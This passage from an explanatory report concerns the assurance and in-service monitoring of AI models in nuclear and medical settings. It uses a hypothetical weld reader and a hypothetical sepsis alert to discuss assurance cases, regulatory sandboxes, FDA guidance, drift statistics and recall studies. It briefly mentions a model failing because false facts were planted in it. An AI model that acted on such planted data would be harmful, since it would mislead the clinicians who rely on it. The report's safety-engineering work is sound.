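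- **Inspectors hurry through unflagged scans.** Some increase in speed is normal. The radiologists in the study by Kim and colleagues took about a quarter less time with AI. An inspector who spends a few seconds on each unflagged scan is probably not reading it.
- **The staffing plan already counts on the model.** Managers have cut posts or shortened schedules, and nobody can name the people who would take over.
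- **Managers keep postponing the drill.** If they consider it too dangerous to switch the model off for a morning with extra staff present, an unplanned outage would be worse.

A dismissal rate of two-thirds does not prove good judgement, because staff could be dismissing the wrong alerts. The licensee can test its inspectors more directly by mixing in scans with known flaws and hiding the model's marks on them. With 20 such scans, an inspector who still finds 90% of unflagged flaws should find about 18, while one who now finds only 58% should find about 12. Waiting for the model to miss 20 real flaws would take 40 years. The licensee would have to keep the test scans out of the plant's real records and vary them so inspectors could not learn to recognise them.

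If the inspectors failed this test, the weld reader would in practice be in region four of the regulators' chart, even if the written procedure required an inspector to sign off on every scan.

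## Making the case to a regulator

The licensee with the hypothetical weld reader has to send its regulator the test results and explain why the plant is safe enough, given those results, the inspectors and the plan for updates. Engineers call this explanation an assurance case, and Britain's nuclear safety cases are one kind.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and doubts

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the model finds at least 90% of the flaws in these welds". Evidence is something that another person can check, such as a test record. An argument is the reasoning that shows why the evidence supports a claim, or why several small claims together support a larger one. A good case also lists doubts, which are reasons the argument might be wrong, with a response to each.

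ONR and the Environment Agency's *Regulators’ Pioneer Fund (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology)*, a report on a 2023 trial, includes a template by Adelard, a British safety-case consultancy. The template divides the argument into three claims: the requirements are well enough defined, the system meets them now, and it will meet them in the future. Adelard adds an easily forgotten side-claim that a system that meets the requirements is acceptably safe.

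A short case for the hypothetical weld reader could follow this template. Its main claim would be that the model and the inspector together miss no more than 1 real flaw in 100 at this site.

| Claim | Argument and evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| **The requirements are right:** if each misses no more than 1 flaw in 10, both miss no more than 1 in 100 | Hazard analysis, and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | Both may miss the same faint flaws |
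| **The model meets its target now** | It found 29 out of 29 flaws in test scans from the site's alloys and scanners | Manufactured flaws may be easier to find than natural cracks |
| **The inspector meets the same target** | Tests with known flaws and the model's marks hidden | Inspectors may read more carefully if they suspect a test |
| **Both will keep meeting it** | A frozen model, a list of approved scanners and regular drills | With five flaws a year, nobody would notice a slow decline |

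The first claim is the weakest because it assumes that the misses are independent. With a correlation of 0.3, the main claim would be false even if the other three rows were true. Running more tests on the model alone would not fix this. The licensee could raise both targets to 97%, or claim only that one flaw will get through every five years and show that the plant's other protections can cope with that. The second option seems more honest, since the site can hardly measure the correlation.

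Small doubts also add up. An assessor who is 95% sure of each of the four claims may be only 80% sure that all four are true, because in the worst case the four 5% doubts do not overlap. With 20 such claims, that confidence could fall to zero.

### Confirmation bias and Assurance 2.0

The people who write an assurance case usually want the regulator to accept the system. In 2011 Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, warned that asking people to argue that a system is safe encourages them to collect evidence that it is and to overlook evidence that it isn't. She would rather they looked for ways it could be unsafe.

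The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people responsible for its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown for decades. They treated the case as paperwork and left many hazards unresolved.

In 2020, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby responded to such worries with a stricter method called Assurance 2.0. Writers must search for specific reasons why each claim might be false, called defeaters, and record how they dealt with them. The case is finished only when no remaining doubt could plausibly change the decision.

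The method also requires writers to consider how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. One measure of support, for evidence E and claim C, is:

K = (P(E | C) − P(E | not C)) / (P(E | C) + P(E | not C))

A K near 1 means strong support, and a K near 0 means almost none. Suppose a good weld-reading model misses 1 flaw in 20 and a bad one misses 1 in 5. The good model would find 29 flaws in a row 23% of the time, and the bad one only 0.15% of the time, so K is about 0.99. Now suppose the test flaws were so easy that the good model had a 95% chance of finding all 29 and the bad one an 80% chance. K falls to about 0.09, even though the test record would still show 29 detections.

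This only partly answers Leveson. A team that wants approval can list weak doubts and refute them, so the method works best when somebody outside the team searches for the defeaters. Bloomfield is also not a neutral judge of the format, since he was the first author of Adelard's 2021 report on AI for ONR. Still, the format makes some weaknesses hard to hide, because a licensee has to write down that its target depends on misses being independent, which it could have left out if it had sent only test results.

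### Where the existing standards do not fit

For conventional software, much of the evidence is that the developers followed a recognised standard. IEC 60880, whose current edition dates from 2006, covers software for Category A functions such as shutting down a reactor. Under this standard, engineers write down the requirements, turn them into a design and then code, and verify each step against the previous one. Machine learning does not fit this process, because the parameters that determine a model's answers are set by training and not written by an engineer.

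The American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators recommend a gap analysis, in which engineers go through a standard and decide whether the model can comply with each clause as written, achieve the same purpose in another way, or do neither. If it can do neither, the protection the clause calls for has to come from outside the model.

Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for ONR, describes the main gaps between learned models and conventional software. A gap analysis for a learned model might begin like this:

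| What conventional practice expects | Where a learned model falls short | What could partly replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Complete written requirements | Nobody can describe the right answer for every input | A specification for the data, with a minimum score for each kind of case |
| A trace from each requirement to the code | The behaviour is spread across the trained numbers | Records that link each version to its data, settings and test results |
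| Removal of the faults that engineers find | Retraining can fix one error and create others | A complete retest, or a fixed rule that covers the known weakness |
| Tests that cover the software's behaviour | Two similar inputs can give very different outputs | Statistical tests under stated conditions, and independent protection |

IEC 60880 would not apply to the weld reader, which does not control the plant, but the licensee would have to do the same exercise with its inspection rules.

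The gaps are a particular problem in Britain, where the case for nuclear software has two parts. Engineers first show "production excellence", meaning that they followed good practice at every stage. Independent assessors then test and analyse the finished system. Adelard argues that learned models weaken both parts. Good practice in AI may be out of date soon after somebody writes it down, and following it does not remove faults stage by stage as it does with ordinary code. The assessors can do little with a trained model except give it inputs and check the outputs.

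In a companion report, *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), the consultancy Adelard suggests replacing the two parts with more detailed claims about particular properties of a system. It also suggests that the industry start with AI that cannot affect safety functions, then move to AI that conventional equipment can keep within bounds, then to harder cases, and finally to safety-critical uses.

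The route map also makes a useful addition to the regulators' four-region chart, because it covers whether anybody would notice a failure. Adelard rates a failure that significantly affects safety functions as medium risk if people or conventional monitors can detect it, and high risk if they can't. The scheme is for control systems, but the weld reader would rate poorly on it because a missed crack gives no sign that anything is wrong.

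Adelard's route map has three overlapping phases. In the first, lasting one or two years, researchers identify the gaps. In the second, within five years, regulators would accept the first AI systems for undemanding jobs, and in the third, within three to ten years, they would accept systems for critical ones. Adelard drew up the first version in 2021, and in March 2026 it judged that the industry was still early in the first phase. It also considers current AI standards too immature to be a solid basis for assessment, so a licensee has to construct much of its own argument. This takes longer than showing compliance and makes the outcome harder to predict.

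### Trial runs with nuclear regulators

Regulators and companies have practised making such arguments in regulatory sandboxes, where they work through a realistic proposal before anyone applies for permission. Sandboxes do not grant approval, and ONR states that sandbox findings are not a formal regulatory position and that a separate team would assess any real application.

In 2023, Britain's ONR and Environment Agency ran the world's first nuclear sandbox, with two proposed uses of AI. In one, a model would help decide which parts of a plant need inspection. It could recommend parts to inspect, or it could rule some out to reduce inspectors' exposure to radiation. In the other, robotic arms would handle highly radioactive material in a sealed container. The AI would either prevent a human operator from making dangerous movements or run the whole job under remote supervision.

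Adelard's template served as the mock case for both. The participants found ways forward, subject to conditions. They recommended freezing the model, giving it an advisory role first, and adding authority as experience grew. For the autonomous robot, the main change was to replace the glovebox with a container that could withstand any force the arms might exert. The argument that the container would not leak would then depend much less on the AI and more on the strength of the walls, which engineers know how to calculate.

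The group thought it impossible at the time to quantify how often an AI component fails. Where a failure could do serious harm, the report advises users to assume a failure probability of 1. For the weld reader, the inspector would then have to find 99 flaws in 100 unaided. This is a cautious starting point, but the licensee gets no credit for a model that works.

ONR also considered it difficult to use machine learning as a primary argument for the safety of the most important structures and components. The participants found that there might be a lack of good practice for maintaining and testing AI systems once they are in use.

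**The international RegLab.** The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) runs a similar project with organisations from seven countries. About 30 people met in Toronto in October 2025 to consider an AI that monitors live data from many sensors and reports unusual behaviour. NEA's *AI in nuclear operations* lists four aims: finding faults early, managing risk as conditions change, scheduling maintenance, and justifying operation closer to the plant's limits.

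The last aim is much riskier than the other three. A monitor that only adds warnings leaves the existing protection in place, although its false alarms could distract operators. If the plant runs closer to its limits because the monitor has found nothing unusual, operators have less time to react to a fault that it misses. For example, if a fault raises a temperature by 2°C a minute, running 10°C below the limit instead of 40°C cuts the time before the limit is reached from 20 minutes to five.

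The mock case covered safety, security, environmental protection and safeguards (measures against the diversion of nuclear material to weapons). According to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026), the participants insisted on diverse and redundant barriers for operation closer to the limits. For example, a physics model or a set of fixed rules could confirm the AI's output. The participants also wanted tight boundaries to prevent anyone from using the AI outside the conditions in its training data.

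The group agreed that such monitoring could be valuable but did not agree on how to justify it technically. NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* adds that an AI that can explain its output still needs defence in depth where the safety stakes are high. This is sensible because a clear explanation can still be wrong. The participants also left open whether regulators with access to live plant data would share legal responsibility for what happens at the plant.

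A second round, held in Korea in May 2026, considered AI agents that plan maintenance, both under supervision and fully autonomously. NEA's *AI and nuclear safety in focus during RegLab Deep Dive Workshop* (2026) says a public report will follow.

**The British sandbox.** ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) includes a case very close to the weld reader. Rolls-Royce Submarines and the company building the Hinkley Point C power station want to use AI on radiographs, images made by passing radiation through a weld. One model would sort the images into "cleared" and "with defects", and a second would decide which defects need action. A radiographer would review the images with defects that need action but check only a sample of the cleared ones.

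The developers aim to detect 90% of actionable defects at 95% confidence, which is the current industry standard. A numerical claim is reasonable for a target this modest, although the 2023 group had warned against numerical reliability claims. If the test defects were independent and realistic, 29 detections in a row would be enough to support it.

The plan to check only a sample is more worrying. Suppose the model just meets its target and the radiographer checks 1 in 10 of the cleared images. Out of 100 actionable defects, the model would miss ten and the sample would include only one of those, so about nine would get through. A radiographer who detects 90% without AI lets ten through, so the new arrangement would save labour but add very little protection.

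The developers also trained and tested the models only on images of defects, so their tests cannot measure how often the system would flag a sound weld. Since nearly all welds are sound, even a small false alarm rate could create a lot of work. ONR puts the potential benefit at about £20 million for a typical new plant, and false alarms could reduce that.

The second case concerned nuclear waste. One model would analyse video of falling drops of sludge to estimate how runny the sludge is, then advise an operator how far to fill a container. Another would pick out the more radioactive items from low-level waste, and a gamma detector would check its choices. This model currently detects about 80% of the items, while people doing the same job with gamma checks have miscategorised none. If the detector checked only the items the model picked out, it could not find those the model missed.

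The mock cases again addressed whether the requirements were right, whether the system met them, and whether it would continue to meet them. ONR found no fundamental reason why either concept would be incompatible with British regulation, which mostly sets goals and lets the licensee choose the method. This is a weak result because it does not show that any particular model would pass. British law requires licensees to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, so they would also have to compare the AI with other options. ONR acknowledges that real-world data for this comparison are often limited.

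The project did not settle how much retesting each change would require, how to obtain enough images of defects, or whether suppliers will hand over evidence they regard as their intellectual property. ONR plans to review progress with the companies in early 2027.

### What the FDA's 2025 draft asks for

Device makers in the United States get more detailed instructions. In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, on what an application for an AI device should contain. Under the draft, the maker should describe the device, its users and how it fits into their work, and assess the risks, including the risk that users misunderstand its output. The maker should also explain where the training and test data came from and how it kept them separate.

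The FDA wants results for relevant groups of patients as well as an overall score. An application that gave only the invented sepsis alert's overall sensitivity would not show how badly the alert performs for patients taking fever-lowering drugs. The draft also covers cybersecurity and plans for monitoring the device after sale. It recommends a short public summary of what the model is for and how well it works.

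Most of this would fit into an assurance case, but the FDA does not usually ask device makers for a single argument that connects it all. A reviewer can therefore find every document in order and still have to work out whether together they show that the device is safe. The draft guidance is not binding, and the FDA intends to finalise it in fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027.

### Competency tests for generative AI

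On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Generative AI is harder to test than a model that outputs a single score, because the same question can produce many different answers. The paper contains 26 questions and sets no policy. The deadline for comments was 19 October.

The paper assesses risk on two axes. The first is how active the software is, with four levels: providing information, directing a person's actions, acting under supervision and acting alone. The second is how much harm could follow if somebody relied on a wrong output. A program that summarises old notes before a routine visit would rank near the bottom on both axes, and one that orders antibiotics by itself would rank near the top. The nuclear regulators' chart uses almost the same two axes.

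The FDA is considering a competency assessment, modelled on how doctors qualify, to provide evidence about a device before it is sold. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes two stages. The first, benchmarking, would test the device's clinical knowledge, analysis and safety behaviour on standard sets of questions. The second, clinical confirmation, would test it in conditions closer to real care. For example, the device could run in the background on real patients without affecting their treatment, or interact with actors who play patients.

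The comparison with doctors has limits. Someone who passes difficult medical exams can nearly always do the easy parts of the job too, but a model may pass the same exams and still fail on something no examiner would think to test, for example because false facts were planted in it. This makes clinical confirmation more important, although it is slower and more expensive.

The FDA also asks whether it could accept less certainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Suppose the invented sepsis alert used a language model and went on sale on these terms, with a promised sensitivity of 80% but a true one of 75%. In three months the hospitals would see about 750 cases of sepsis, enough to reveal the difference, but by then the alert would have missed about 37 more patients than it would have at 80%. The exchange would be worthwhile only if earlier access to the alert prevented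 more harm than those extra misses caused. It would not work for the weld reader, because its site would have about one flaw in that time, too few to reveal a shortfall.

*FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), by the law firm Covington, points out that the FDA's paper does not explain which generative software counts as a medical device, how much evidence each combination of activity and harm would require, or how the combinations relate to the existing Classes I, II and III. A maker could therefore place its product on the scales for activity and harm and still not know what to do next. Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years.

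Lenz suspects that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are mostly new names for testing that makers already do. Her more basic objection is that makers are supposed to set acceptance criteria before testing, but the paper does not explain how to write them for a device whose outputs vary. She also notes that the FDA has previously offered to accept less certainty before sale in return for later data, but in her experience it has been reluctant to do so. The monitoring proposals may also need new legal powers.

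All these criticisms are fair, but the first three are easier to forgive in a paper written to ask questions. The missing acceptance criteria are more serious, because without them neither the tests before sale nor the monitoring afterwards could show that a device had failed.

### One site or many hospitals

A nuclear licensee makes the case for one site, so it can name the scanners, alloys and inspectors involved. Its case can cover the whole system, including what happens when the model is wrong. The licensee may buy the model from a contractor, but ONR says the licensee remains legally accountable. It therefore needs staff who understand the model well enough to challenge the supplier, and ONR reports that such skills are scarce in the industry.

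A device maker makes the case for a product that hundreds of hospitals may use, so it can collect far more evidence than a single site and spread the cost over many customers. If the product depends on someone else's language model, the maker still has to evaluate the finished device. The FDA's discussion paper suggests that developers of such models could voluntarily file information with the agency for device makers to cite. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), such a file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently.

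The maker's evidence usually includes little about a particular ward. It may show that the sepsis alert detects 80% of cases, but not that one hospital's nurses will find three in four of the cases the alert misses. A nuclear licensee would have to include the equivalent claim about its inspectors. A hospital could write its own short assurance case for the alert, using the maker's results to support the claim about detection and its own drills to support the claim about nurses, though the FDA's application process does not require this.

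The nuclear approach repeats a lot of work. If 20 licensees used the same weld reader, each would need its own case. They could share the evidence about the model and add their own evidence about scanners, alloys and inspectors. ONR expects that lessons from one application could speed up the next, but the new user would still have to revalidate the system.

Both approaches can rely too heavily on the final human reviewer. Adelard warns that organisations often add a reviewer as a "liability sink", who takes the blame for errors they could not realistically have detected. The third claim in the weld reader's case guards against this by requiring the licensee to show with tests that the inspector can find the flaws that the model misses.

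## Watching the model in service

Tests before installation show how the hypothetical sepsis alert performed on past patients. The hospitals also need to know whether it still works in its third winter, after a new blood analyser and a change in treatment guidelines. The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC consider continuous monitoring of deployed models essential. They want it to cover a model's accuracy, error rates and bias, as well as the physical plant around the model.

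### What to check, from fastest to slowest

Monitoring starts with the model's **inputs**, because they are available immediately and can be checked without knowing the right answer. A run-time check can reject one patient's strange record, while monitoring compares a whole week of records with the data used to test the model. Suppose a blood test that the alert relies on was missing for 30% of patients in the test data and is missing for 40% this week. The hospitals admit about 960 patients a week, so chance typically moves that figure by only about 1.5 percentage points. Something has probably changed at the laboratory.

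One common measure of drift, the population stability index, sorts an input into groups and compares each group's original share, e, with its current share, a:

PSI = Σ (a − e) · ln(a / e)

For the missing blood test, the index is about 0.04. Values below 0.1 count as stable under a rule of thumb from credit scoring, but this change could badly affect a model that depends on the test. The index measures how much the data have changed, and someone still has to work out whether the change matters. The index would also miss a new definition of sepsis, because the inputs would stay the same.

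**Outputs** are nearly as quick to check. The alert issues 7,100 warnings a year, or about 137 a week. If the weekly count varied only by chance, it would usually fall between about 115 and 160.

A count like this would have been useful in the first wave of COVID-19. Wong and colleagues, who had tested the Epic sepsis model at Michigan, compared the model's alerts at 24 US hospitals before and after COVID-19 arrived in 2020. The number of patients fell by 35% because the hospitals had postponed planned operations, but the number of alerts rose by 43%. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Michigan's hospital turned its alerts off that April because there were too many. Some of the extra alerts may have been correct, since the remaining patients were sicker and COVID-19 can itself lead to sepsis. The study counted alerts without checking whether they were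 correct, so it doesn't show how much accuracy fell.

Smaller declines do not show up in the count. If the hypothetical alert's sensitivity fell from 80% to 75%, it would raise only about three fewer true alerts a week.

**User behaviour** includes how quickly staff respond and how many alerts they dismiss. Nurses may notice a problem before it appears in any statistic, but they may not tell anyone. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* that doctors who find a tool useless may ignore it, and nobody has a reason to file a report. It is safer for the software to record dismissals automatically.

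**True outcomes** come last because they take the most time and work, but only they measure sensitivity directly. The 600 patients a year that the alert misses are hard to find because they are scattered among 42,900 admissions without an alert. A random sample of 500 of those records would contain about seven missed cases. Reviewers would do better to start with records that show signs of suspected infection, such as a blood culture followed by antibiotics.

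### How many cases it takes to notice a decline

Suppose the hospitals want to detect a fall in sensitivity from p₀ to p₁. They accept a 5% chance of a false warning when nothing has changed, and want an 80% chance of a warning when the fall is real. The number of confirmed cases they need is approximately:

n = [1.645 · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 · √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

The 1.645 comes from the 5% limit on false warnings, and the 0.842 from the 80% chance of detection. For a fall from 80% to 75%, n is about 420.

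| Fall in sensitivity | Confirmed cases needed | Sepsis hospitals | One weld site | Twenty weld sites together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% to 78% | About 2,530 | 10 months | 500 years | 25 years |
| 80% to 75% | About 420 | 7 weeks | 84 years | 4 years |
| 80% to 70% | About 110 | 2 weeks | 22 years | 1 year |
| 80% to 60% | About 30 | 4 days | 6 years | 4 months |

The weld reader's target is 90%, which makes a decline slightly easier to detect. Detecting a fall from 90% to 85% would take about 250 flaws, but accumulating that many at one site would still take 50 years.

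The 5% applies to a single test. Hospitals that ran a new test every seven weeks would have about a 30% chance of at least one false warning a year, even if the alert never changed. Testing the running total every week would make false warnings even more common, unless the hospitals set a stricter limit.

A cumulative sum chart is designed for continuous checking. To detect the same fall in sensitivity, from 80% to 75%, the chart keeps a running total that rises by 0.223 each time the alert misses a case and falls by 0.065 each time it detects one, but never goes below zero. The steps, +0.223 and −0.065, are the natural logarithms of 0.25/0.20 and 0.75/0.80, the probability of each result at 75% sensitivity divided by its probability at 80%. The total tends to drift down if sensitivity is 80% and climb if it is 75%. The hospitals investigate when the total crosses a limit, which they choose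 by simulating how often a model with 80% sensitivity would cross it. The chart can react to a sudden collapse within days, but it does not solve the lack of flaws at the weld site.

### Why outcomes can mislead

Outcomes may not be known until long after the model makes its prediction, as with the two-year wait in the MASAI breast-screening trial. Sepsis develops much faster, but if hospital staff took six weeks to confirm each diagnosis, the seven-week test would take 13 weeks. By then, an alert whose sensitivity had fallen to 75% would have missed nearly 40 more patients than at 80%.

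A useful alert also changes the outcomes it predicts. Suppose that staff respond to 400 of the 2,400 true alerts so early that those patients never meet the formal definition of sepsis. The records would then show 400 extra false alarms and 2,600 cases of sepsis, of which the alert detected 2,000, or 77%. The alert would appear less accurate because it had helped staff prevent sepsis. If its makers retrained it on these records, it could start to classify such patients as low risk.

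Alerts can also cause the opposite error, making the model look more accurate than it is. An alert prompts more blood tests, which reveal mild cases that doctors would otherwise have overlooked. These cases all count as successes for the model, while similar cases without an alert never enter the records. The hospitals could reduce both errors by having reviewers judge each patient's condition at the time of the score, without seeing whether there was an alert. Running the alert silently for some periods, as in the drills, would also provide cleaner data.

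Averages can also hide a failure at one site. Suppose one hospital, with 300 of the 3,000 cases a year, buys a new analyser and the alert's sensitivity there drops from 80% to 50%. Overall sensitivity falls only to 77%, a change that would take about 20 weeks to detect. Monitoring that hospital separately would reveal the drop after 17 cases, or about three weeks. An alert that still met its target would detect 10 or fewer of those 17 cases only 4% of the time.

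But if the group had ten hospitals of that size and checked each one this way, about one round in three would produce at least one false warning. Lowering the limit to nine detections would reduce that to one round in ten, but the chance of catching the real failure would fall from 83% to 69%. The hospitals therefore have to choose which groups to monitor separately. The best candidates are groups with a known reason to differ, such as a new scanner or a different laboratory.

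### What a nuclear site can use instead

A licensee cannot wait 84 years, so it has to learn from something more common than real flaws. One option is a steel test block with known flaws. Inspectors have to scan the block again with their current equipment, which would reveal a worn probe or a changed scanner setting. Running stored scans through the weld reader would reveal little, since a frozen model always gives the same answer to the same file.

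The model's scores also contain more information than its yes-or-no answers. Suppose the block has 30 flaws and the model still flags them all, but its scores for 25 of them are lower than last year. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall, 25 or more would fall in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tests. The engineers could look for the cause before the model missed anything. The test cannot show whether the model has become worse at detecting a kind of crack that the block does not contain.

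False alarms on sound welds, which ENIQ suggests monitoring, are another signal. If the model falsely flags 5% of 600 scans in one shutdown and 10% in the next, the count rises from 30 to 60, far more than chance would explain. Inspectors already check each flag, so counting the false alarms takes almost no extra work.

Pooling records of real flaws from 20 sites also helps, provided the sites all use the same version of the model and record results in the same way. The sites should compare their results with each other, because the pooled average could hide one bad scanner.

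Near-miss reports help sites learn more from the flaws that do occur. For the weld reader, a near miss is a flaw the model missed and the inspector found. If the model and the inspector each independently miss 1 flaw in 10, the 20 sites would have about nine near misses a year and one flaw that both miss. Nuclear operators already exchange reports of faults and close calls, and could add model errors to that system. Each report should include the scan, the model version and the scanner settings, and each site should state how many flaws it found in total. Without that total, nine near misses could mean a poor model or a year with many flaws.

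### Recalls and adverse event reports

MAUDE, the FDA's main database of device problems, lacks such totals. Makers, importers and hospitals must report certain deaths, injuries and malfunctions, while individual doctors and patients may report voluntarily. Babic and colleagues linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to 823 AI-enabled devices. A system that identifies microbes accounted for 319 reports and a blood glucose meter for 275. These counts may be high because the products are widely used or because their makers report more carefully than others, so they do not show that either product is unsafe.

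The reports are often incomplete or misleading. None gave the location of the event, and almost a third had no date. Two reports recorded deaths, but the text of both indicated that the device was not to blame. A report of an injury after a false negative heart scan turned out to involve an analyst's mistake. A patient-monitoring system had only two reports, but both described emergency alerts that never reached the intended staff.

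Better forms would fix some of this, but single reports can't reveal drift. In an example from Babic and colleagues, a device gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, and only 30 have it. No single wrong prediction proves a malfunction, because an 80% chance allows for one error in five. Someone has to compare all 100 predictions with the outcomes to see the fault. Finding that a model works badly for one group also requires comparing many predictions with outcomes. Babic and colleagues propose that makers report every three months on significant changes to training data or conditions of use, and check for differences between groups of patients. This would help, although makers can report only the changes they know about.

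Recalls are a stronger sign that something went wrong, but they are rare and slow. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 60 of 950 devices had a total of 182 recall events. Of the 182 events, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all devices that reach the market by the same route. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the 182. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

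*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports recalls for 43 of 903 devices, with a median of 458 days between authorisation and recall. This is not directly comparable with the earlier, shorter result, because Lee and colleagues counted every recall event, while this study counted each device once. The invented hospitals could run their seven-week test nine times in 458 days.

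Reported problems with how people used a device were a notable warning sign of recall. Of the 31 devices with such reports, 12 had a recall, compared with 31 of the other 872. After adjustment for other factors, the recall rate was 3.3 times as high, but the 95% interval runs from 0.97 to 10.7. For devices with missing information about clinical studies, the ratio was 1.4 (0.84 to 3.5). Ren and colleagues accepted an association if it had at least an 80% probability of being in the stated direction, which is a lenient standard, so the result about missing information is little more than a reason to look further. Neither study shows that better trials would have prevented the recalls.

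Ren and colleagues searched MAUDE and the safety notices of 18 European countries, and 22 of the 43 recalled devices appeared in neither. A hospital that waited for public reports would have had no warning for about half of these devices. The recall figures also leave out problems that makers fixed with an ordinary software update, so a device with no recalls may still have had faults.

### How many hospitals check their models

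Hospitals therefore need their own checks, and many have some in place. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports that 58.1% of US hospitals using machine learning in a 2024 national survey monitored it after installation. The review *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites this as evidence of a systemic failure. But the figure appears to count only hospitals that monitored all or most of their models. Including those that monitored just some, the share was 79%. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* explains that the survey asked about evaluation with the hospital's own data. A single check a year could count as such evaluation.

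Newer evidence is more limited. TechTarget's *AI testing, validation common but inconsistent across healthcare providers* reports on interviews with 27 American health leaders in May and June 2026. Of the organisations that had bought AI from outside suppliers, 92% said they evaluated it, but only 44% of leaders had a dedicated testing environment. Some used "validation" to mean checking that a tool fitted the workflow, while others meant tracking accuracy and drift. With so few interviews, the percentages are only a rough guide to the country.

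The number of models is also growing quickly. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, up from 32% a year earlier. The Virginia health system Inova has about 70 AI features in use and adds 12 or more a month, according to TechTarget's *As AI tools multiply, health systems are centralizing AI management*. Inova used to track them in spreadsheets and Word documents. If each feature needed one day of review a month, 70 would occupy three or four people full-time, and the features added over a year would require about seven more people. Hospitals will have to monitor the riskiest models closely and accept lighter checks on the rest.

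### Responding to a warning

A hospital should decide what each warning will lead to before it turns the model on, just as makers should fix acceptance criteria before testing. The limits should allow for some variation. The review that cites the 58.1% figure also describes a COVID-19 diagnostic model whose area under the curve averaged about 0.70 in its first 19 weeks of use but varied from 0.66 to 0.74. For the invented sepsis alert, the plan might include these thresholds:

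| Warning | Response |
|---|---|
| A key blood test is missing for 5 percentage points more patients than in the test data | **Investigate:** call the laboratory and check the data connection that day |
| Fewer than 100 or more than 175 alerts in a week | **Investigate:** review a sample of patients within two days |
| One hospital's alert detects 9 or fewer of 17 cases | **Restrict:** nurses there score every patient by hand until someone finds the cause |
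| It detects 322 or fewer of 420 cases, and the decline began with an update | **Roll back:** return to the previous version |
| The alert does more harm than the manual method that would replace it | **Withdraw:** turn it off and start the outage procedure |

Rolling back to an earlier version of the model fixes a problem only if the new version caused it. If a new blood analyser caused it, the old version will probably fail too. The hospital also needs to have kept the old version and confirmed that it still works with the current records system.

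Withdrawing the model can be worse for patients than keeping it, even though it seems more cautious. At 75% sensitivity, the alert would miss 750 cases a year, and nurses who found three in four of those would overlook about 190. With the alert off, the same nurses would overlook a quarter of all cases, or 750. The hospitals should therefore keep a weakened alert running while they repair it, unless its false alarms are causing harm or staff have stopped looking for sepsis themselves. A licensee that doubts the weld reader can withdraw it more safely, though the shutdown would last a few extra days.

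Retraining is usually the slowest response, because it needs new data, a retest and perhaps a regulator's approval. It is also the wrong repair for a broken data connection, since the model would learn to work with faulty inputs and might fail again once an engineer fixed the connection.

### Vendor or hospital

At a nuclear site, the licensee is responsible for monitoring. In medicine, the duty is split between manufacturers and health systems. *From Bench to Bedside* notes that the FDA's 2025 draft guidance asks manufacturers for a monitoring plan. A paper from Duke University (2026) argues that health systems have their own legal and ethical obligations to identify and manage risks to patients, and that for AI this should include monitoring each model.

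Neither the maker nor the hospital can monitor the sepsis alert alone. The maker can compare hundreds of hospitals but usually cannot see which patients later turned out to have sepsis. The hospital has those records but may have too few cases to notice a small decline, and it may not know that the maker has changed the software. The maker can also be unaware of changes made by its own suppliers. Covington reports that the FDA has asked how device makers could detect updates to language models they buy from other companies, for instance through contracts or technical controls. A purchase contract for the sepsis alert should at least require the maker to announce every new version and the hospital to return confirmed outcomes.

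Someone also needs the authority to act. In November 2026 Marcus Schabacker, who runs the patient-safety nonprofit ECRI, urged hospitals to settle who has it before they introduce a tool, as Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports. One person may override a single output, another may suspend the device across a unit, and a third may decide that it is safe to restart. For the sepsis alert, a nurse could override an output at any hour. The seven-week test is not much use, though, if only a committee that meets monthly can suspend the alert across the unit.

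Outside standards for monitoring AI in hospitals are mostly voluntary so far. In June 2026 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, launched a voluntary certification for responsible AI use that covers monitoring, according to HIT Consultant (2026).

The FDA is still gathering ideas about what good monitoring requires. *Request For Public Comment* (2025) asked which measures hospitals and makers use, where their data come from, how they combine automatic checks with expert review, what triggers a closer look, how they respond to declining performance, and how users' behaviour affects performance over time. The agency wanted to hear about methods already in wide use with real patients, and stressed that it was not proposing any policy. Comments closed on 1 December 2025. Schabacker says that ECRI now has an FDA contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in real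 use and is looking for hospitals to take part, though he gave no timetable.

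## Getting permission to change an approved model

If monitoring shows that the hypothetical sepsis alert has become less accurate, its maker can retrain it on newer records and test it again. Someone then has to decide whether the existing approval still covers the new version. Medical and nuclear regulators both allow some changes without a new application, but they differ on which ones.

### Advance plans for medical devices in the United States

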